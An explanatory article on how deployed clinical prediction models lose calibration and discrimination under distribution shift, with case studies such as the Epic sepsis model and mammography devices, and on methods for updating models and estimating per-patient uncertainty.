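# Uncertainty, Shift Detection and Self-Recalibration in Deployed Medical AI

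## How a clinical model's predictions can go wrong after deployment

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that estimates the probability that a patient has a disease or will suffer a later event. Developers fit it to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know, and hospitals then run it on new patients. Such models range from calculators of ten-year heart-disease risk to neural networks that read scans. They all rely on new patients resembling past ones, but over time hospitals replace equipment, adopt new treatments, take in different people and redefine diseases. Researchers call any difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it is later used on *distribution shift*.

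Simple arithmetic can correct some of the resulting errors, and software could do this unaided. Other errors can't be detected in the data until patients' outcomes arrive. How much of the correction can safely run without a person's approval therefore depends on what has gone wrong.

### From a patient's record to an alert

Hundreds of hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index, a model that warns of patients about to get worse. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford Hospital used it. Every 15 minutes, software takes 31 clinical measures from the patient's electronic record and computes a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk of an emergency team call, a transfer to intensive care, cardiac arrest or death. The hospital tested the vendor's formula on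 6,232 of its own patients and chose 65 as the threshold for action. When a patient's score reaches 65, the nurse and physician get an alert and hold a short structured meeting with a checklist. For patients near the threshold, the study estimated that the intervention cut the rate of emergency calls, intensive-care transfers and arrests by 10.4 percentage points, with a wide confidence interval (0.8 to 20.1). This estimate covers the combined effect of the model, the alert and the meeting, not the effect of the score alone.

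The index is a form of logistic regression. In the simplest version of that method, training finds a weight for each input. At the bedside, the software adds the weighted inputs into a score, z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, and converts the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Staff act if p reaches a threshold t.

The threshold expresses a medical trade-off. Doctors often use 10% for surgery on ovarian tumours. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains that, at this threshold, up to nine women with benign tumours may undergo advanced surgery for each woman with cancer who does. In general, using a threshold t means accepting up to (1 − t)/t unneeded treatments for each needed one. These ratios hold only if the predicted probabilities are right.

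### Calibration and discrimination

*Discrimination* is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Calibration* is how closely predicted risks match observed risks. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but even a woman at extreme risk of cancer would then fall below the threshold for surgery.

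Their running example is ADNEX, a model of the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and a later study tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019. The AUC in the later group was 0.91, which is high. The probabilities were nonetheless too low, and several measures describe how:

- The *observed-to-expected ratio* divides the number of outcomes that occurred by the number the model predicted. ADNEX scored 1.23, so 23% more women had cancer than it predicted.
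- The *calibration intercept* is the amount one must add to every patient's log odds to make the average prediction match the observed rate. The target is 0, and a positive value means the model underestimates risk. ADNEX had 0.81, which multiplies the odds by about 2.25. On average, a stated risk of 10% stood for something like 20%.
- The *calibration slope* describes spread. The target is 1. Below 1, predictions are too extreme (high risks too high, low risks too low), and above 1 they are too timid. ADNEX had 0.93, close to the target.
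- The *expected calibration error* sorts patients into groups by predicted risk, takes the gap between predicted and observed rates in each group regardless of sign, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Its value depends on how one draws the groups, and it gives no direction.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk each, in a hospital that treats anyone at 15% or higher. The model predicts 200 outcomes, but only 100 of these patients would have the outcome if untreated, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 0.5. The hospital treats all 1,000, including 900 who do not need it. That is nine unneeded treatments for each needed one, while a 15% threshold allows at most 5.7. The group's real risk is 10%, so under the hospital's own rule none of them should be treated.

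Suppose also that the model overstates every patient's odds by a factor of 2.25. A displayed risk of 40% then corresponds to a true risk of about 23%, and a displayed 10% to about 5%. The patients' ranking stays the same, so the AUC does not change, and a hospital that tracked only the AUC would miss the error. But every patient with a displayed risk between the 15% treatment threshold and about 28% now gets treatment that an accurate probability would have spared them.

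*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British calculators of heart-disease risk, using a validation study of two million patients. The calculators ranked people by risk almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At a 20% risk threshold, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2, which was well calibrated.

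### Three kinds of shift

Here, x stands for a patient's inputs and y for the outcome. P(x) is the mix of patients a hospital sees, P(y) is the overall frequency of the outcome, and P(y|x) is the risk for a patient with given inputs, which is what the model estimates.

In *covariate shift*, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. A clear example is a model built on younger patients that a clinic applies to older ones, where age and the other inputs still predict the disease in the same way. A new scanner is a common but doubtful example, because it counts only if an image of a given appearance carries the same risk as before. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of an expert group that the UK medicines regulator convened. It describes a software update to mammography machines that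 tripled the rate at which an unchanged AI system recalled women for further tests, and classes this as covariate drift. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) puts changes of imaging equipment in a different class, in which the same disease produces different images, so that P(x|y) changes. This classification fits the mammography case better. If the same breast now yields a brighter image, a given brightness no longer indicates the same risk, so P(y|x) has changed.

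The right fix depends on the type of shift. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitors there record vital signs differently. In their example, engineers reweight the data to match the new hospital's inputs, which is the standard fix for covariate shift, but performance barely improves because the measurements needed to be corrected instead.

*Label shift* is a change in P(y) while P(x|y), the appearance of sick and of healthy patients, stays the same. An epidemic causes label shift when it makes a disease more common without altering its symptoms. Each patient's risk then changes too. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a sepsis model moved from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis to one where 20% do. By Bayes' rule, every patient's odds of sepsis rise by a factor of (20/80) ÷ (10/90)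 = 2.25, the ratio of the new prior odds to the old. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% therefore has an actual risk of 36%. Moving the model in the opposite direction would cause the overtreatment in the worked example above. Pure label shift is the easiest case to correct automatically because adding one constant to every patient's log odds fixes the whole model.

*Concept drift* is a change in P(y|x), the probability of an outcome given the inputs. For example, a new treatment may lower the death rate among patients whose admission records look just like last year's. The inputs need not change, so software that monitors only the inputs can miss the drift. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of general-purpose models for tabular data, tested an extreme case by scrambling which outcome went with which inputs while leaving the inputs unchanged. On nine of ten datasets, accuracy fell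 by 52 to 98 percentage points, but the study's shift detector performed almost exactly as it did with no shift. When the study changed only the proportions of the outcomes, accuracy barely changed, but the detector raised an alarm wherever the inputs had shifted substantially.

Butler and colleagues judge that in healthcare several components usually change together, so a shift is seldom of one pure type. For example, Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a model of coronary artery disease that was built on patients of whom 31% had the disease and then applied in Innsbruck, where 44% did. Label shift alone would have made its predicted risks too low, but they were too high (calibration intercept −1.04) and too extreme (calibration slope 0.63). A program that detected the higher prevalence and raised every patient's predicted risk to match would have made the errors worse.

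### Uncertainty about one patient

Calibration concerns groups. For a single patient, even a well-calibrated probability leaves two sorts of doubt, which call for different responses.

*Aleatoric uncertainty* exists because similar patients have different outcomes. If a model correctly puts someone's five-year risk of death at 0.3, about 30 of 100 such people will die within five years, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. This isn't a fault in the model, and neither more training data nor an update can remove it. *Epistemic uncertainty* is doubt about whether 0.3 is the right number, and more relevant data would reduce it. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) built a model of death after a heart attack from only 500 patients. It estimated one person's risk at 0.24, with a 95% interval from about 0.08 to 0.58. The same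 method applied to 40,830 patients gave much more stable estimates.

More patient records from one hospital, such as Leuven, do little to establish what holds at another, such as Malmö. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, trained 59,400 models of ovarian cancer risk at each of several sample sizes and applied them all to the same 100 women. When only the training sample varied, the central 95% of a woman's risk estimates spanned 0.22 on average with 400 training patients and 0.04 with 10,000. When the modelling method, the way of measuring tumours and the hospital that supplied the data also varied, the span was still 0.39 with 10,000 patients. On average, 11% of those models classified a woman differently from the majority at the 10% risk threshold for surgery. The large training sets were synthetic, generated from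 about 1,000 real patients in Leuven. The average AUC stayed between 0.92 and 0.93 throughout, so two models with equally good AUCs can lead to different operations for the same woman.

### Locked models, updates and the decisions inside them

According to a 2019 discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), most of the AI devices it had cleared by then were *locked*. A locked model's parameters stay fixed until someone releases a new version. A self-updating model, which the FDA's glossary calls a continual machine learning model, has a defined process for changing its own behaviour, so the same inputs may produce a different output later. Locking prevents harmful updates, but *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) warns that it also lets the model's performance decay as its surroundings change.

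There are two main ways to update a model. *Recalibration* changes only how the model's score becomes a probability. The usual method shifts and stretches the log odds, so patients keep their order and the AUC stays the same. *Retraining* refits the model on newer data and can reorder patients, which may make the ranking better or worse. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) examined updates that add a new kind of data, such as laboratory results, which only some patients have. An update that improved prediction overall also moved patients without the new data down the alert lists. They lacked the data because doctors had not ordered the tests, so they may have moved down without being any healthier.

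Either sort of update involves three decisions, and a hospital can automate any of them while leaving the others to people:

- **When to update.** A calendar can settle this, or a statistical alarm, or a clinician's complaint.
- **What update to compute.** Someone or something must choose between recalibration and retraining, and pick the patients to learn from. Feng and colleagues place an investigation of the cause before this step, since the fault may lie in how the hospital collects its data.
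- **Whether to release it.** The new version has to replace the old one at the bedside, or not.

A model at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York screens inpatients daily for malnutrition and refers those at high risk to dietitians. In *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, Liou, Scott and colleagues (2024) found an AUC of 0.81 but a calibration intercept of −1.17, a large overestimate of risk that any reasonable alarm would have caught. Detecting the overestimate would not have settled how to correct it, because it was worse for women (−1.49) than for men (−0.88), which raised the question of whether to apply one correction to everybody or a separate one to each group. They recalibrated the model on about 50,000 patients and tested it on 17,278 later ones, for whom the intercept was −0.07.

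The update improved calibration, the measure that had prompted it. But sensitivity, the share of malnourished patients whom the model flags, fell from 0.75 to 0.35, because the corrected probabilities were lower and fewer patients reached the cut-off. Liou and colleagues expect that a lower cut-off would recover some of that sensitivity. Software that released the update as soon as calibration improved, without changing the cut-off, would have flagged fewer than half as many malnourished patients as before. The right cut-off can't be determined from calibration alone, because it depends on how many unneeded referrals the dietitians can accept for each patient they would otherwise miss.

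## How much clinical models degrade on new patients and hospitals

Researchers test a model on new patients by running it, without retraining it, on records from another hospital (*external validation*) or from later years (*temporal validation*). Few developers do this. Marconi and Cabitza (2025), in *Show and tell*, searched nine leading medical informatics journals from 2010 to 2023 and found that only 3.7% of the machine-learning papers mentioned a test on outside data, though their keyword search will have missed some. Even in intensive-care sepsis, fewer than half of the studies reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026) reported external validation. The known figures therefore come from models that researchers tested, and it is hard to say whether the rest would do better or worse.

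### Moving a model to another hospital

How much a model's performance falls depends heavily on the hospital it is moved to. In *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, Pardo, Gómez and colleagues (2026) took a neural network trained on Boston patients to predict death in intensive care. They ran it unchanged on 1,653 stays in Amsterdam, 1,830 in Bern and 15,567 at hospitals across the United States, then retrained it on local patients from each database.

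| Database | AUC, unchanged model | AUC after local retraining | Calibration slope after local retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boston (home) | 0.942 | 0.965 | 3.53 |
| Bern | 0.868 | 0.986 | 3.28 |
| US, many hospitals | 0.834 | 0.955 | 3.21 |
| Amsterdam | 0.489 | 0.974 | 2.78 |

In Amsterdam, the unchanged model ranked patients no better than chance. Pardo and colleagues checked that the units and data fields matched, and they attribute the failure to differences in the patients and in how staff take measurements. Those differences can't be the whole explanation, because they also cite a different mortality model that reached about 0.87 on Amsterdam records, also unchanged. The failure also depended on something this network had learned in Boston that did not hold in Amsterdam.

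All these AUCs come from an easy version of the task. The network uses data from the last 48 hours of a stay, so it has to distinguish patients close to death from patients about to leave the unit. When the team moved the window back by 72 hours and retrained the models, the AUCs fell to between 0.73 and 0.79.

The calibration slopes are the more surprising result. A slope near 3 means the predicted probabilities are far too close together. Patients' real log odds are spread about three times as widely as the model's predicted log odds. If the Boston model predicts twice the odds of death for one patient as for another, the real odds differ by a factor of about 12 (2 to the power 3.53). In Amsterdam the factor is about 7. With a slope of 3 and no other error, a displayed risk of 30% would mean a real risk of about 7%, and a displayed 70% would mean about 93%.

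The slope is steepest at the home site in Boston, so the move between hospitals is probably not the main cause. All the retrained networks used a class-balanced focal loss, a training objective that gives extra weight to the rarer outcome and to hard cases. Objectives like this can distort probabilities even when the patients have not changed, so much of the slope probably comes from the training method.

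The software applies fixed cut-offs to the probabilities and shows clinicians one of four states, such as "dead within 48 hours". Because of the distortion, whatever its cause, the display never settled on that state for 54% to 85% of the patients who died, depending on the database. Yet the same networks ranked patients well enough to identify 89% to 95% of the deaths with a suitable cut-off. Pardo and colleagues leave open whether recalibration and new cut-offs would give a useful warning time.

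A companion network that predicts discharge within 48 hours showed the opposite pattern. After retraining, its calibration slopes were close to ideal (0.81 to 1.01), but its AUCs were only 0.70 to 0.82. Without retraining, its AUC was 0.72 in Boston and 0.55 to 0.65 elsewhere. Discharge depends on free beds and local policy as well as physiology, so what the network learned at one hospital transferred poorly to others.

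### The Epic sepsis model

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known example of a model failing in new hospitals. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it after its release in 2018. Epic, the records company that sells it, reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. In 2021, Andrew Wong's team at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 admissions and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged a third of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. In 2023, Lyons and colleagues found AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled these results with one more study in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* and found an AUC of 0.65.

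In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025. Its AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, similar to or better than Epic's own figures. The old version, run silently on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. All four systems had tuned the new model first, so the study doesn't show how it performs without local tuning.

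Even after tuning, the same score meant different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would need to alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Even with each hospital's own threshold, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The AUCs also leave out some patients, because Epic advises ignoring scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases from the evaluation.

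Epic's other tools show that a vendor's reported AUC poorly predicts performance at a given hospital. For the Deterioration Index, which Stanford used for its alerts, Patel and colleagues found an AUC of 0.79 over 542,983 encounters, close to Epic's 0.80. But its AUC at single sites ranged from 0.63, in a group of 500 COVID-19 patients, to 0.85. The AUC of Epic's End-of-Life Care Index fell from a reported 0.89 to 0.76.

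### New machines and new settings

A model can also fail within one screening programme because of the imaging device. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial AI system on 22,673 mammograms taken in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen in 2022 and 2023 on Siemens, GE and Philips devices. The system scores each examination from 0 to 100. With a single threshold of 23 for all devices, it flagged 90.5% of the cancers on Siemens and GE images but 65.7% of those on Philips images. The Philips figure is imprecise because it rests on 35 cancers (95% interval 48% to 81%). Among cancers that the screening radiologists had found, the median score was about 75 for both Siemens and GE but 28 for Philips. According to an executive at the AI company, most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

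Part of this was a difference in the scale of the scores, which a separate threshold can correct. Lowering the Philips threshold to 16 raised sensitivity on Philips images to 77.1%, still well below the other two devices. Even that figure is probably optimistic, because Blum and colleagues chose the threshold on the same images they tested it on. They suggest that some programmes may have to stop using the AI on certain devices.

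Not every product has this weakness. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023) tested another system on 275,900 mammograms. Its sensitivity stayed between 76.9% and 79.9% on UK images from Hologic, GE and Siemens scanners. But *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) found varied settings across screening equipment, and several software versions in use at once on Hologic machines alone. These differences could alter the images an AI system receives, so knowing a scanner's manufacturer may not be enough to predict how the system will perform.

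### Altered questions for language models

Language models that answer medical questions face a different kind of unfamiliar input when a question is reworded or has irrelevant or false information added. Older models handled this badly. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) lists an early test in which distracting sentences cut performance by 20% for LLaMA2-7B and 38% for Mistral. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less affected, but in another test minor rewording sometimes changed GPT-4's answer.

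Rewording now seems to do less harm than false content. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), replacing professional terms with lay ones lowered the accuracy of small open models by an average of 1.8 percentage points and did not lower GPT-4.1-Nano's. Inserting misleading statements lowered accuracy by 6.8 and 8.0 points, respectively. Individual models varied widely. Llama 3.1-8B stayed stable across tasks, while Mistral-7B's accuracy dropped heavily on two of the three question sets. Specialist training does not reliably protect models either. In the multilingual test *CLINIC* (2025), models tuned on medical text answered less consistently than large general-purpose ones, although they did well against deliberately misleading noise.

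These medical tests used small models or models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show whether the strongest systems of late 2026 still fail. The closest evidence comes from a non-medical test, *Brittlebench* (2026). Altered inputs reduced accuracy about as much in commercial frontier models as in open-weight models, although the frontier models started from a higher level. Paraphrases reduced accuracy comparatively little in that test too.

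### The same model, years later

Over time within one health system, a model's calibration usually fails before its discrimination. Davis and colleagues showed this in a 2017 study, summarised in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023). They built several models of kidney injury in hospital, from logistic regression to neural networks, using 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals, and tracked the models' performance through 2012. The AUCs stayed around 0.75, but all the models increasingly overestimated risk as the frequency of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

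EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, drifted further. Across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland, the ratio of observed to expected deaths fell from 0.73 in 2001 to 0.37 in 2011. In 2001, 4.1% of patients died, against a predicted 5.6%. In 2011, 2.8% died, against a predicted 7.6%. The most likely explanation is that surgery became safer while surgeons took on patients whose records made them look sicker.

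*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* (2026) found the same pattern when it applied a model of severe tooth loss, built on a 2016 US survey, to later rounds up to 2024. The AUC fell from 0.864 to 0.850, a change few monitoring programmes would notice, but the observed-to-expected ratio fell from 1.01 to 0.79, meaning the model had come to predict more cases than occurred.

This happens because many changes shift all patients' risks together, as when surgery becomes safer for everyone or a hospital starts to record a diagnosis less often. The model still ranks patients correctly, so the AUC holds, but its probabilities are wrong. Some apparent overestimates have a different cause, which is that clinicians act on a correct warning and prevent the outcome. Moving a model to another hospital can change what its inputs mean, which disrupts the ranking as well. So recalibration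 can repair the kidney-injury models or EuroSCORE, at least on average, but it would have left the Boston network at chance in Amsterdam.

Calibration error can change direction over time, even when a model's discrimination is stable. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (2026) froze a score from 2015 and applied it to four later surveys. The AUC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, and the calibration slope between 0.99 and 1.01, but the observed-to-expected ratio was 0.83 in 2017, 0.92 in 2019, 1.02 in 2021 and 0.90 in 2023. If a program had scaled every prediction down in 2017 to match that year's attempts and kept that correction, attempts in 2021 would have exceeded its predictions by about 24%, compared with about 2% for the original score.

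A model can be poorly calibrated on new patients even when its inputs show no detectable shift. In *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* (2026), a later group of 152 patients did not differ detectably from the original group in any of the model's six inputs or in how often the outcome occurred. The AUC was 0.88, but the calibration slope was 0.58, so the predictions were far too extreme. The group is small, and a slope this low so soon after development may mean that the model overfitted the original 928 patients.

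### Models that stayed stable

The performance of some models barely changes for years. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested models of kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at two German hospitals, with more than 370,000 cases. They trained the models on data from earlier years and tested them on data from 2018 to 2021 at one hospital and 2019 to 2021 at the other. Both periods include the start of the pandemic. Neither AUC nor net benefit, a measure that weighs correct alerts against false ones, changed significantly from year to year for any model. The kidney-injury models also kept their calibration, unlike Davis's.

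Most of Cabanillas Silva's team work for Dedalus, a health software company, and they were testing their own models. At the community hospital, the share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert rose by 45%, from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although the frequency of sepsis was 1.7% in both years. They think alerts probably increased because patients' records came to contain more observations. The AUC at that hospital barely reflected the change, falling only from 0.963 to 0.956.

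Other reports of stability are harder to judge because many give only the AUC or its equivalent. *Predictors of conversion from major depressive disorder to bipolar disorder* (2026) reports that a model in Catalonia, which predicts which patients with depression will develop bipolar disorder, scored 0.747 on patients from 2010 to 2015 and 0.741 on those from 2016 to 2019. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (2026) describes a kidney-injury model that Taiwanese hospitals trained jointly, with AUCs between 0.76 and 0.87 on outside data. It also describes an intensive-care model whose AUC stayed above 0.80 in later years and at other sites. But it cites an earlier review that found such studies seldom report calibration. Since calibration tends to worsen before the AUC does, a steady AUC is weak evidence that a model's probabilities are still accurate.

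When researchers do report calibration, the results vary widely. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* (Alabi, Akinpeloye and colleagues, 2025) describes readmission models at 38 Japanese hospitals, built on data from 2015 to 2017 and tested on data from 2018 and 2019. Their calibration slopes stayed between 0.88 and 1.05. The paper also describes two models of emergency visits in Colombia, which had slopes of 1.2 and 12.2 on outside patients.

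### Declines that an average hides

A good overall figure can hide a group for whom the model is getting worse. In the Swiss mammography data, the AI's overall sensitivity at the shared threshold was 83.8%, but its sensitivity on Philips images was 65.7%.

Models also degrade over time. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, built models to predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery from 2013 records of US veterans, and tested them every quarter until 2023. The study covers 1.74 million operations, including those from 2013. Accuracy and calibration worsened for all three models, most of all for readmission. The pneumonia model lost accuracy among both Black and White patients, but more among Black patients, which widened the gap between the two groups. The accuracy gap between women and men grew in all three models. Because women accounted for only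 about 9% of the operations, a drop of ten percentage points in a model's accuracy for women alone would have lowered its overall accuracy by less than one point.

A calibration gap between groups can narrow because the model gets worse for one of them, as happened between the sexes when the pneumonia model deteriorated for men. Recalibrating on data from all patients together can also leave a gap in place. Davis and colleagues had an automatic procedure do this four times for the pneumonia model. Accuracy improved for both Black and White patients, but the gap that had opened between them remained.

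Wong and colleagues compared the second Epic sepsis model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that it mostly followed how common sepsis was in each group, with no major exceptions. The model's average performance therefore doesn't seem to hide a major problem in any of these groups.

Such comparisons work only for groups the hospital records. Azizmalayeri (2026), in *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, found that predictions for intensive care patients and predictions of falls were worse for patients unlike those in the training data. These patients may not share an age, sex or ethnicity, so a report broken down by those categories could miss them.

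## Estimating the uncertainty of a single prediction

A warning attached to each prediction could flag patients for whom the model is unreliable, even when it performs well on average for their group. Software has to produce the warning before anyone knows the outcome, so it can use only the patient's input data and existing models. The common methods measure how extreme the model's output is, how much several models' predictions for the same patient differ, or how different the patient is from those in the training data.

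### The softmax score and temperature scaling

A neural network that chooses among K diagnoses computes a number for each, z₁ to z_K. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

With two diagnoses, this reduces to the logistic formula, and the difference between the two numbers is the log odds. Developers often treat the largest probability as the network's confidence, which requires no extra computation.

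On new patients these scores tend to be too high. Once a large network classifies nearly all of its training patients correctly, it can still lower its training error by making the z's bigger, which pushes every probability towards 0 or 1. *Temperature scaling*, which Chuan Guo and colleagues popularised in 2017, shrinks the z's again. Developers leave the trained network unchanged and divide every z by the same number T, the temperature. They choose the T that makes the known outcomes of patients outside the training set most probable. In a two-diagnosis model, T = 2 reduces log odds of 4 (a probability of 98%) to log odds of 2 (88%). Because T is a single number, estimating it takes little data and almost no computing.

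Temperature scaling assumes that scores will relate to outcomes in future patients as they did in the patients used to fit T. In a two-diagnosis model, it only divides the log odds by T, so the fitted T is roughly one divided by the calibration slope. The Boston intensive-care network, with a slope of 3.53, would need a T of about 0.28. Temperature scaling cannot correct an error that multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, as in pure label shift, because that requires adding a constant to the log odds.

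Temperature scaling also doesn't identify unfamiliar patients, because it uses the same T for everyone. Many networks compute a piecewise linear function, and the last linear piece continues beyond the range of the training data. If that piece slopes upward, a patient with an extreme laboratory value can get a score of 99.9% even if the training data included no similar patients.

### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

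A *deep ensemble* replaces one network with several, often five. Developers train networks of the same design on the same patients, but start each from different random weights and give it the patients in a different order. For a new patient, the software runs every network, averages the probabilities and records their spread. *Analyzing the role of model uncertainty for electronic health records* (2020) cites evidence that a different random start alone can change a well-tuned network's individual predictions.

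Training and running an ensemble of five models takes about five times as much computation as a single model, and storing it takes about five times as much space. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation* describes this as often infeasible when time is short in radiotherapy that staff re-plan at each session. The method also assumes that random restarts will find the different explanations that the data allow, which is doubtful.

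*Monte Carlo dropout* gets varied predictions from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step, so that the network doesn't come to depend on any one of them. Normally all the units are switched back on after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, the software keeps switching units off at random during use, runs the same patient's data through the network perhaps 30 times, and treats the results as if they came from 30 networks. Developers train and store only one network, but each prediction takes 30 runs. Under certain assumptions, the runs approximate draws from a Bayesian model. In practice, the spread of the results depends on the share of units the developer chooses to switch off.

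### Bayesian networks and Gaussian processes

Both techniques are shortcuts to a calculation that Bayes' rule prescribes. Let W be the network's weights, and X and Y the inputs and outcomes of the training patients. Developers start with a prior, p(W), which describes the weights they consider plausible before seeing data. The data then update it:

p(W | X, Y) = p(Y | X, W) p(W) / p(Y | X)

The prediction for a new patient x averages over all possible weights, each counted according to its updated probability:

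p(y | x, X, Y) = ∫ p(y | x, W) p(W | X, Y) dW

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. A *Bayesian neural network* approximates it by learning a mean and a spread for every weight, which roughly doubles the number of parameters. The software then draws many sets of weights and averages their predictions. The usual version assumes that each weight varies independently and follows a bell curve. *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation* (Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which this assumption made the estimated uncertainty too small in the gaps between groups of training patients.

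A *Gaussian process* puts the prior directly on the predictions. It assumes that patients with closer inputs have more similar log odds. The correlation is often set to ρ = e^(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between two patients and ℓ is a length that sets how quickly the correlation falls with distance. With a single, noise-free training patient, a new patient's prediction keeps a share 1 − ρ² of its prior variance, which is 22% at d = ℓ/2, 63% at d = ℓ and 98% at d = 2ℓ. Far from all the data, the prediction returns to the prior average, with the prior's full uncertainty.

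The computing time for the exact calculation grows with the cube of the number of training patients, so large datasets need an approximation. One is the *spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process*, or SNGP. A neural network condenses the inputs, and an approximate Gaussian process makes the prediction from the result. Each layer of the network is limited in how much it can stretch the distances between inputs. One run gives both a risk and a variance. The method relies on distances inside the network reflecting medically important differences.

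### Splitting the total into two parts

Given several predictions for one patient, a standard calculation separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. It uses *entropy*, which for a yes-or-no outcome is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when the outcome is certain. For members with probabilities p₁ to p_M and average p̄:

- Total uncertainty is the entropy of the average, H(p̄).
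- The aleatoric part is the average of the members' own entropies.
- The epistemic part is the total minus the aleatoric part. Its formal name is the *mutual information* between the outcome and the choice of member, and it measures how much knowing which member to believe would reduce doubt about the outcome.

| Five members' probabilities | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
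| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

In the second row, the members' entropies are 0.469, 0.722, 1, 0.722 and 0.469, which average 0.676. A screen that showed only the average prediction would display 50% for both of the first two patients. But if the members are trustworthy, the first patient's outcome is equally likely to go either way, and further review would add little. For the second patient, the members disagree, and a clinician who has seen similar cases might be able to tell which prediction is right. The third row contains no warning of either kind, and it would look the same if all five members were wrong.

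The split also works poorly for rare outcomes. Suppose one ensemble member gives a risk of 1% and another 10%. Their odds differ by a factor of 11, and in a hospital that treats at 5% they would lead to opposite decisions, yet the epistemic part is only 0.03 bits. Risks of 23% and 77% differ by the same factor in odds, but give 0.22 bits. Blattmann and colleagues use the variance of the log odds instead of entropy for a related reason, which is that entropy peaks at a predicted risk of 50% however well the data support that prediction.

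### Why ensemble members agree and are wrong

Disagreement between ensemble members reveals an error only if the members make different errors. If a hospital uses its portable X-ray machine only for the sickest patients, traces of that machine in an image predict death. All five members of an ensemble can learn this pattern because it lowers the training error of each. At a hospital that uses portable machines for everybody, all five then overestimate the risk. Starting from different random weights doesn't remove the shortcut, and ordinary training doesn't make members differ on kinds of patients missing from the training data. Blattmann and colleagues cite evidence that large networks often end up at very similar solutions.

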